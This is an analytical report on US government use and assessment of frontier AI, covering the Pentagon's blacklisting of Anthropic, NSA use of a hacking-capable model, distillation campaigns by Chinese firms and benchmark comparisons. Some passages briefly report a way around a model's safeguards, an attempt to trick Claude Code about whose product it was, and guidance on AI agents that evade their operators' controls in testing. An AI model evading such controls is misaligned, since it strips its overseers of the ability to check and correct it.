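In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the company's model for offensive hacking, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

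That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", as part of talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

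Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services without the limits. The government normally reserves the supply-chain risk label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

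The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 9 March Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). By April the courts had temporarily stopped the wider ban but not the Pentagon's. Anthropic could still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

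The NSA kept using Anthropic's models even though it is part of the Pentagon. In April Axios reported that the agency was among about 40 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Axios also reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, and that one source described the guidance as a way to "save face" and bring Anthropic back in.

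In May the New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved continued supply of the model to the NSA. A contract then near completion barred the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" wording. If that account is right, the White House let the NSA accept a limit much like one the Pentagon had refused.

The NSA learned something about its own networks from using Mythos, though it is not clear how much. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had described Mythos getting into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) gives both accounts. Even in the official's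 account, the agency was using an advanced model to look for weaknesses in secret systems that Anthropic could not have tested itself.

Reports also differ on how the NSA uses Mythos against foreign targets. The Financial Times described offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The New York Times later described experimental use: the agency tested the defences of US military networks and evaluated how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA may well use the model for both offensive operations and experiments.

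### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department's export controls of 12 June interrupted some of this work. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told the treasury secretary about a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the sister model of Mythos 5. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw both models. He refused, arguing that the flaw was narrow, and the department imposed the controls. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users and foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access everywhere.

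On 19 June some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find flaws, also lost access, according to a US official cited by Defense One. They had been authorised to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. One of Defense One's own sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely but reserved the right to reconsider.

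Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but they briefly and unintentionally disrupted the NSA because of the way its staff were getting the model.

### The rulings and the position now

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed system. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating right after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

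On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the answer depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates. They also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

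The majority's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers, since they all train their models and can offer updates. Anthropic differed from the others in that it had openly refused some uses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with support from former CIA director Leon Panetta and others. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

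For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other departments can use it. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That answer does not rule out use by the NSA, which in August had exemptions that let it use versions of Mythos.

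### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that a military unit that has built its work around a model cannot easily replace it mid-operation, so the unit needs to know beforehand that the model will do anything the law allows. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect a "private veto over lawful operations". The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* also stresses that voters can hold officials, but not a corporation, to account for how the country fights.

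This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it may do and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. It is a much weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original directive did.

Anthropic's case is partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This is useful to an agency trying to understand AI, whether or not it accepts the limit. The company that trained a model probably knows more than anyone else about where it fails, and its admissions of failure deserve attention because it has commercial reasons not to make them.

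Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. An agency may lawfully hold many separate pieces of data about a person that no analyst would have time to combine, but a model could combine them for millions of people. A rule that permits every lawful use offers little protection if the law relies on such work being too laborious to do.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, makes a related objection to NSPM-11. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, flagged others for extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that Trump's replacement tells agencies to respect rights but gives little guidance on how. It also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy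 of American "citizens", although privacy protections cover many noncitizens too.

Trump's memorandum banned "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, so some of the missing detail may come later. But the ban depends on what counts as unlawful, which Nguyen wants Congress to decide. That seems better than leaving it to a negotiation between a company and the department that wants to use its product, especially since the next company may accept any terms.

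### Depending on a vendor and on the rest of government

Anthropic did not cut off the NSA during its dispute with the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, and placed engineers inside the agency even while suing the Pentagon. It perhaps kept helping because the NSA is a valuable customer and the company wanted to show off Mythos. Both serious threats to the NSA's access came from other parts of the government. The Pentagon's blacklist would have ended that access without an exception from the White House, and the Commerce Department's controls did end some of it for a while.

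The rules in NSPM-11 would not have prevented either. The no-disable clause restrains companies and adversaries but not other departments, and the termination clause gives agencies another reason to drop a supplier. An agency head can now grant a waiver, which is more orderly than getting the chief of staff's personal approval, but the waiver lasts a year at most and the next agency head might not renew it.

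An agency that loses access to a model keeps its test results, its knowledge of the flaws it found in its own networks, and its staff's experience. But it can no longer check the next version, and at the current pace of progress that soon matters more than what it kept. The NSA could reduce the damage by running its own standard tests on each model as soon as it arrives and by securing access through its own contract instead of relying on a company's early-access programme.

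Buying from several companies helps most when their models are about equally good. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the NSA had no obvious substitute that it could run on its classified networks. By August, OpenAI and other developers had models with similar hacking abilities, so the NSA may have depended on one company for only a few months. But those could be the months when an agency most needs to know what the newest model can do.

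The designation could also make other developers less frank. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that has found a weakness in its model might now keep quiet about it to avoid proposing a restriction. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and it would be hard to detect.

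Congress may have trouble learning from contractors why an agency lost a model, or what a developer told the agency about the model's flaws, and may have to get the answers from the agency itself. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Crowell & Moring notes that the order also covers subcontractors.

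## Exchanging security and threat information with AI companies

AI developers and intelligence agencies often know different things about the same attackers. A developer can see which accounts send its model suspicious requests, and an agency may have intercepted the messages of the people who run those accounts. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered officials to build partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The stated purpose is security, but an agency can also infer something about what foreigners lack from what they are trying to steal.

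### What the government can offer

Trump gave the task to the secretaries of war and energy, the DNI and the NSA's director, who is to work through the AI Security Center. According to the White House text, the partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises, help with vetting staff, protection for data centres, security research that companies could not do alone, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. Agencies could already share threat intelligence with AI companies, as CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* points out, so the memorandum mainly added an instruction and a deadline.

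Companies have good reasons to want this help. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence and weapons expertise among the things no private firm can replicate. Data centres have also become more attractive targets at times of international tension, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), and an operator cannot find out by itself which foreign military is studying its power supply.

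In a joint red-team exercise, NSA specialists might attack a developer's network with the company's consent, using methods they have seen foreign hackers use, while the company's staff try to catch them. The company would learn where its security is weak, and the NSA would learn how a frontier developer stores its models and who can access them, which it needs to know for the guidance on AI theft that Congress ordered in 2025.

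Vetting applicants is more delicate. A developer can check an applicant's references but not whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted the applicant. An agency might know, but might be unable to tell the company how it knows, or even what the problem is. The company would then have to reject someone for reasons it could not examine. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so mistakes could be common and unfair. In April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published a letter with questions for AI companies about how they vet and monitor staff with privileged access.

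### What the deadline produced

Officials had until 3 October 2026 to develop the partnerships. They have not publicly announced any under section 4(c). In mid-November the NSA's web page for its AI Security Center still described partnerships without naming a company or an agreement.

Around the deadline, in September, three agencies published an advisory about Chinese companies. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September concerns the companies' internal controls. Jay Clayton, the current DNI, leads a new Super Intelligence Force that first met on 15 October, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*.

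Officials may have made agreements that they and the companies prefer to keep quiet, and the two sides were certainly in contact. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer at least three developers had been telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. But VandeHei does not connect those conversations with section 4(c), and the companies might have had them anyway.

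### Getting a classified warning to a company

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign government hackers discuss a flaw in the software that an American developer uses to manage its computers. The flaw may be unremarkable, but the NSA classifies its report, mainly to protect how it got the messages. If the developer suddenly fixes the flaw, the hackers may guess that someone is reading their messages and change how they communicate.

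The NSA could write an unclassified version that anyone at the company could read, leaving out the source and just advising the company to check a certain program for intruders. But security teams get a lot of advice like that, and they couldn't tell that this warning was based on the attackers' own words.

Alternatively, the agency could brief a company employee who has a clearance. That person would understand how serious the threat was, but would then have to persuade colleagues who lack clearances to fix the problem without telling them why. That would be hard if the repair meant stopping a training run that costs millions of dollars.

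OpenAI and Anthropic have at least some people who can join classified discussions. In April 2026 each company gave House committee staff a classified briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The number of their employees with clearances is not public. A new Top Secret clearance takes most of a year, and the government normally gives clearances only to citizens, so an agency may be unable to brief the engineer who knows the system best.

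Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, explains in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) why exchanging threat information is harder for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and government have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. For biology, she finds no established mechanism, and the relevant intelligence is highly classified. A developer deciding which questions its model should refuse may therefore not know which steps are difficult for real weapons programmes. Hersman wants a "fusion center" for AI threats, where government and industry would bring such information together before a crisis.

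### Getting a company's finding to an analyst

On 30 September 2026 a specialist team searched an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco for surveillance equipment and found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. The company reported the device to the FBI, restricted a suspect's access in stages, and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with investigators, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). The FBI arrested the man, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October.

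OpenAI said its own models had helped identify the employee it accused of planting a recording device in its office. Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and that door records or camera footage may have identified him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

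The finding led to an arrest in nine days. For intelligence analysts to use it, someone at the FBI would have to write a report on how the device worked, which meetings it was meant to record and who might have wanted the recordings, and then send that report to other agencies. Prosecutors might want to limit how widely it circulates before a trial.

Prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations, but their complaint does not explain what he wanted to do with them, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that the incident showed how far people would go to "supplant our leadership", but the analyst could not conclude from the published allegations that a foreign government was involved.

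The FBI encourages companies to contact it early. Its director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". In a public video, Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the bureau's counterintelligence division, warned that foreign officers pose as consulting clients, often using AI-generated personas. They ask for a harmless research paper and later for company secrets. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* adds that some foreign agents get remote jobs at the companies they target. Citizen Portal reports that the FBI is willing to meet local firms, take leads and offer help.

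This outreach probably matters more to a start-up with no security department than to OpenAI. It also reflects a change in where the secrets are. Feith argues in *New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that counterintelligence was easier to organise when the most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and defence firms. The FBI's director received Trump's memorandum, but Trump did not name the FBI among those responsible for the new partnerships. A developer that finds a spy might call the FBI, which can make arrests, and the office that Trump told to build the relationship might hear about it second-hand.

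### Developers' published threat reports

AI companies also publish accounts of how hostile users misuse their products. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Iran had used its models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. According to Frudd, the company also found that an operation linked to China had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies.

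Such cases give analysts a kind of evidence that hardly existed a few years ago. A foreign officer who asks a model to sort ship sightings reveals what data the officer has and which part of the job is hard. Anthropic also described people affiliated with the Chinese government who used Claude together with Chinese AI systems. If they kept the difficult tasks for Claude, that might indicate how good the Chinese systems were, though they might also have found Claude more convenient.

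The published cases are not a representative sample. Each company sees only its own service and chooses which cases to describe, and catching a spy is good publicity. Developers also have no record of what people do with open-weight models on private computers. Google has a wider view than most because it also runs email and cloud services. Sandra Joyce, who leads its threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee in June that the group builds "the most complete threat picture" to disrupt adversaries (Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

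A developer and an agency may also disagree about how to respond to a discovery. The developer will want to close the account of a user targeting American ships, while the agency might prefer to watch for another month. A private warning before publication would let them discuss it, but federal privacy law restricts when communications providers can give the government the content of customers' messages without a court order, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the provider's own property.

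ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 on AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing, and that the guidance also recommends notifying the government.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the weaker model can also learn how to approach a problem. The developer never gets the stronger model's parameters, but it avoids much of the expense of producing good training examples itself. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. American developers object when a rival distils their models without permission and in breach of their terms of use.

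Developers look for patterns of use because no single question identifies a distiller. These patterns include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A software firm that leaves AI agents working overnight could look similar. Distillers hide by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which disguise where requests come from, and by spreading the requests over many accounts and cloud services. Each American company therefore sees only part of a campaign.

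AI companies were the first to notice attempts to copy their models. Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and Google later documented attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China, ASIS International reports. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly blamed firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

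The most detailed government account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September. The agencies accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

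| Company | Period alleged | American models named | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Reasoning, writing and legal skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Many, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer service and image creation |
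| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent skills for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of the allegations are very specific. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development and tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product. But they supported none of their allegations with account records, intercepted messages or other data that a reader could check.

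The lists also contain oddities. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the named models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released one of those models, GPT-5, in August 2025, and Anthropic released another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind and given the wrong period. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for anyone to download and adapt. These problems suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully, but they do not refute the accusation, which fits what several American companies had reported.

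Companies had publicly accused at least four of the six firms before the agencies did. In June, for example, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). So the agencies probably relied heavily on the companies' records. But an American developer's records would not normally show what officials in Beijing know, so they probably weren't the main basis for the agencies' claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. In the agencies' standard vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent. Saying that the government was aware is also a weaker charge than saying that it directed the activity.

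Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Shepard reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. The size of the campaigns is not enough to determine how much of China's progress is due to distillation.

The agencies advised developers to secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers or move them to a weaker model. They also urged companies to compare what they had seen. Anyone may pass the advisory on, so it reached small developers and cloud resellers that would never get a classified briefing, but DeepSeek could read it too. The agencies warned that distillers check for such countermeasures, so the most useful details, such as which accounts to block in a given week, have to go through private channels.

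### Why companies and agencies hold back

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about Chinese copying through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, welcomed the plan but wanted more explicit government oversight so that the companies could share more.

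Antitrust law is one reason that competitors might want the government involved. Three rivals that exchange lists of fraudulent accounts are unlikely to be accused of breaking it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added a temporary exemption in 2015. But if the three agreed to stop serving a particular reseller, that could look like a boycott. It is also unclear whether the exemption, written with hackers in mind, covers a customer who pays for an account and breaks the terms of use.

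Trade secrets are harder to deal with. To report a distillation campaign fully, a developer might have to reveal how it detects suspicious users and which of its model's skills the copiers valued most. A report on a break-in could describe the layout of the developer's network. The government also takes advice from people who work for the developer's competitors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected voluntary sharing to prove insufficient as the drawbacks of openness grew.

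Several agencies may ask for the same report. The FBI would want evidence of a crime, the NSA technical details of the attack, and CISA anything that might help other companies protect themselves. Trump told agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their approaches to industry, but only "when practicable". Sending a single report to all of them would save the company time, but it would also expose the company's secrets to many more people, which might make the company less candid.

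Companies also fear that the government will use what they share to restrict them. After the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June, Hersman found that trust between the government and frontier developers was "running low". VandeHei reports that when developers told officials about their progress on encryption, the administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and largely approves of it.

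The government could hardly promise to ignore a report that a model might break widely used encryption, though it could more easily promise not to punish a company for reporting that it was hacked. The 2015 law already limits how far the government can use shared threat indicators to regulate the companies that supply them. But an indicator is typically a technical sign of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. A developer's warning about what its unreleased model can do, which is the information intelligence agencies most need from it, would probably not qualify.

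## Assessing foreign AI

When a Chinese company distils an American model, the American developer's records may show which skills the Chinese company wanted. An intelligence agency also has to judge which skills the company's own models already have, which they will have next year and what the Chinese government could do with them. Much of the evidence is public, so a large part of the agency's work is choosing what to examine and interpreting it.

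### Setting priorities

US intelligence agencies decide what to collect partly through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking of topics and countries. Translators, satellites and human sources are limited, so raising one topic's priority usually leaves fewer of them for others.

In NSM-25, Biden gave his staff and ODNI 90 days to review these priorities. He mainly wanted the agencies to get better at spotting foreign intelligence threats to American AI and related industries such as chipmaking, so the review focused more on foreign spying than on foreign models. It was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office and DeepSeek released R1, a model that soon alarmed policymakers in Washington and investors.

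In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, Trump told the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers everything from chips and data centres to models, their uses, and foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. It is so broad that the DNI must still choose between, say, Huawei's chip production and a new surveillance system in one province. Trump set no deadline and asked for no report, though he did tell the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The framework that ranks intelligence priorities is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether foreign AI has moved up.

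In *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a memo for the incoming Trump administration, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project recommended putting some technology and economic topics in the framework's top two tiers and collecting on future capabilities as well as current ones. It argued that the agencies still devoted most of their effort to traditional security threats.

### Collecting the evidence

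Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. An analyst can download such a model, test it and take it apart. The accompanying technical papers often give the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the type of chip. Patents and job advertisements provide further details. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a story carried by NDTV, Reuters reporters used more than 300 such documents to trace how Chinese teams train on American models' answers.

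Chips are harder to follow. A laboratory's supply of advanced chips limits which models it can train and how many copies it can run. Analysts can estimate that supply from sales records, satellite images of data centres and electricity use, but Chinese companies have also rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department has recently tightened its rules on such rentals, and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) has delayed its releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have missed both the rented capacity and its loss.

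Secret sources are most useful for things nobody publishes, such as unreleased models, military orders and a company's private dealings with officials. An intercepted test result might reveal more about upcoming models than published papers do. It might also mislead, because a researcher who wants more money from Beijing has reasons to exaggerate.

The public doesn't know how well the agencies collect such secrets. The Special Competitive Studies Project believes outside analysts are ahead of the agencies on several subjects, including Chinese chip production. It wants the National Intelligence Council to keep a library of the best outside work. It also proposes that the DNI take over the CIA's open-source unit and add at least 100 staff. That proposal looks more relevant now that the CIA has moved open-source intelligence out of its digital directorate.

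### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4

CAISI has published the most detailed government measurements of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
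|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

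V4 did nearly as well as the American models on the last three tests, which are public, but much worse on PortBench and the ARC puzzles, whose questions are not public. In its report, DeepSeek had described V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's results put it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek could have got the better result without cheating, because developers naturally report the tests on which their models do well, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA to check that it was running the model properly. But CAISI's result still depended on which fields it included and its decision to weight them equally. V4 would have looked better if mathematics had counted for more, and worse if hacking had.

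To combine the tests, CAISI used a method developed for school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have a more than 90% chance.

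CAISI also compares costs, which affect how widely people use a model. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, found the company's models behind American ones on cost as well as performance. By 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven tests. CAISI has also counted downloads, which an analyst worried about Chinese influence abroad would want to know as well as test scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own.

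### Turning scores into months

Officials tend to ask how many months China is behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month. An analyst can estimate the lag by dividing the gap between two models' scores by that rate. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.33 in July, when the leading public American model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.48. The gap of 5.15 points comes to about 4.4 months.

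A second way is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score and count the months since then. Applied to Epoch AI's figures, the two methods give these results:

| Chinese model | Release (2026) | Score | Leading US score | Lag from the yearly rate | First US model to match it | Lag from the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.00 | 158.55 | 6.5 months | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
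| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.24 | 161.71 | 10.7 months | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | 162.48 | 4.4 months | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 came out four days apart, and their scores differ by less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Yet the estimated lag is five or six months for Kimi K2.6 and nine to eleven for V4, partly because OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.5 Pro, between the two. V4 was also not the best Chinese model that week by this index, so CAISI's estimate of eight months may describe DeepSeek's lag better than China's.

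The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. If the two errors are independent, the 4.4-month lag could be anywhere from about one to eight months. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

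A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American progress doubled to 28 points a year, the lag implied by Kimi K3's 5.15-point gap would shrink to 2.2 months, even though the Chinese model was no better. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so an analyst who reports only months could mistake faster American progress for faster Chinese progress.

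The choice of benchmark can matter even more. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models only 3% behind, based on LiveBench scores of 81.1 for a DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, as Tom's Hardware reported. That is a gap of 28%. New American models and a change in the second index explain some of the difference. To convert either percentage into a lag in time, an analyst would also need to know how quickly scores on that test usually rise.

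These comparisons all leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one of the models that METR examined in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3, and including that model's score would probably have widened the gap. Moonshot may also have been training a better model than K3. But American developers have held back some of their strongest models, while Chinese developers have won users by publishing theirs quickly, so public scores probably understate the American lead.

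Such errors could affect important decisions. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, discusses a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow AI development. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If the government accepted that argument, misjudging the lead by three months would be a serious mistake.

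### When a rival works differently

Analysts can learn from American models what a given score means in practice, but American companies are a poor guide to how a Chinese laboratory reached that score. Intelligence analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the mistake of assuming that a foreign rival thinks and works as Americans do. In the early 1970s, American analysts saw the Soviet MiG-25's large wings and great speed and took it for an agile fighter made of advanced materials. After a pilot defected with one in 1976, they examined it and found a heavy aircraft, built mostly of steel and designed to fly fast in a straight line and intercept bombers.

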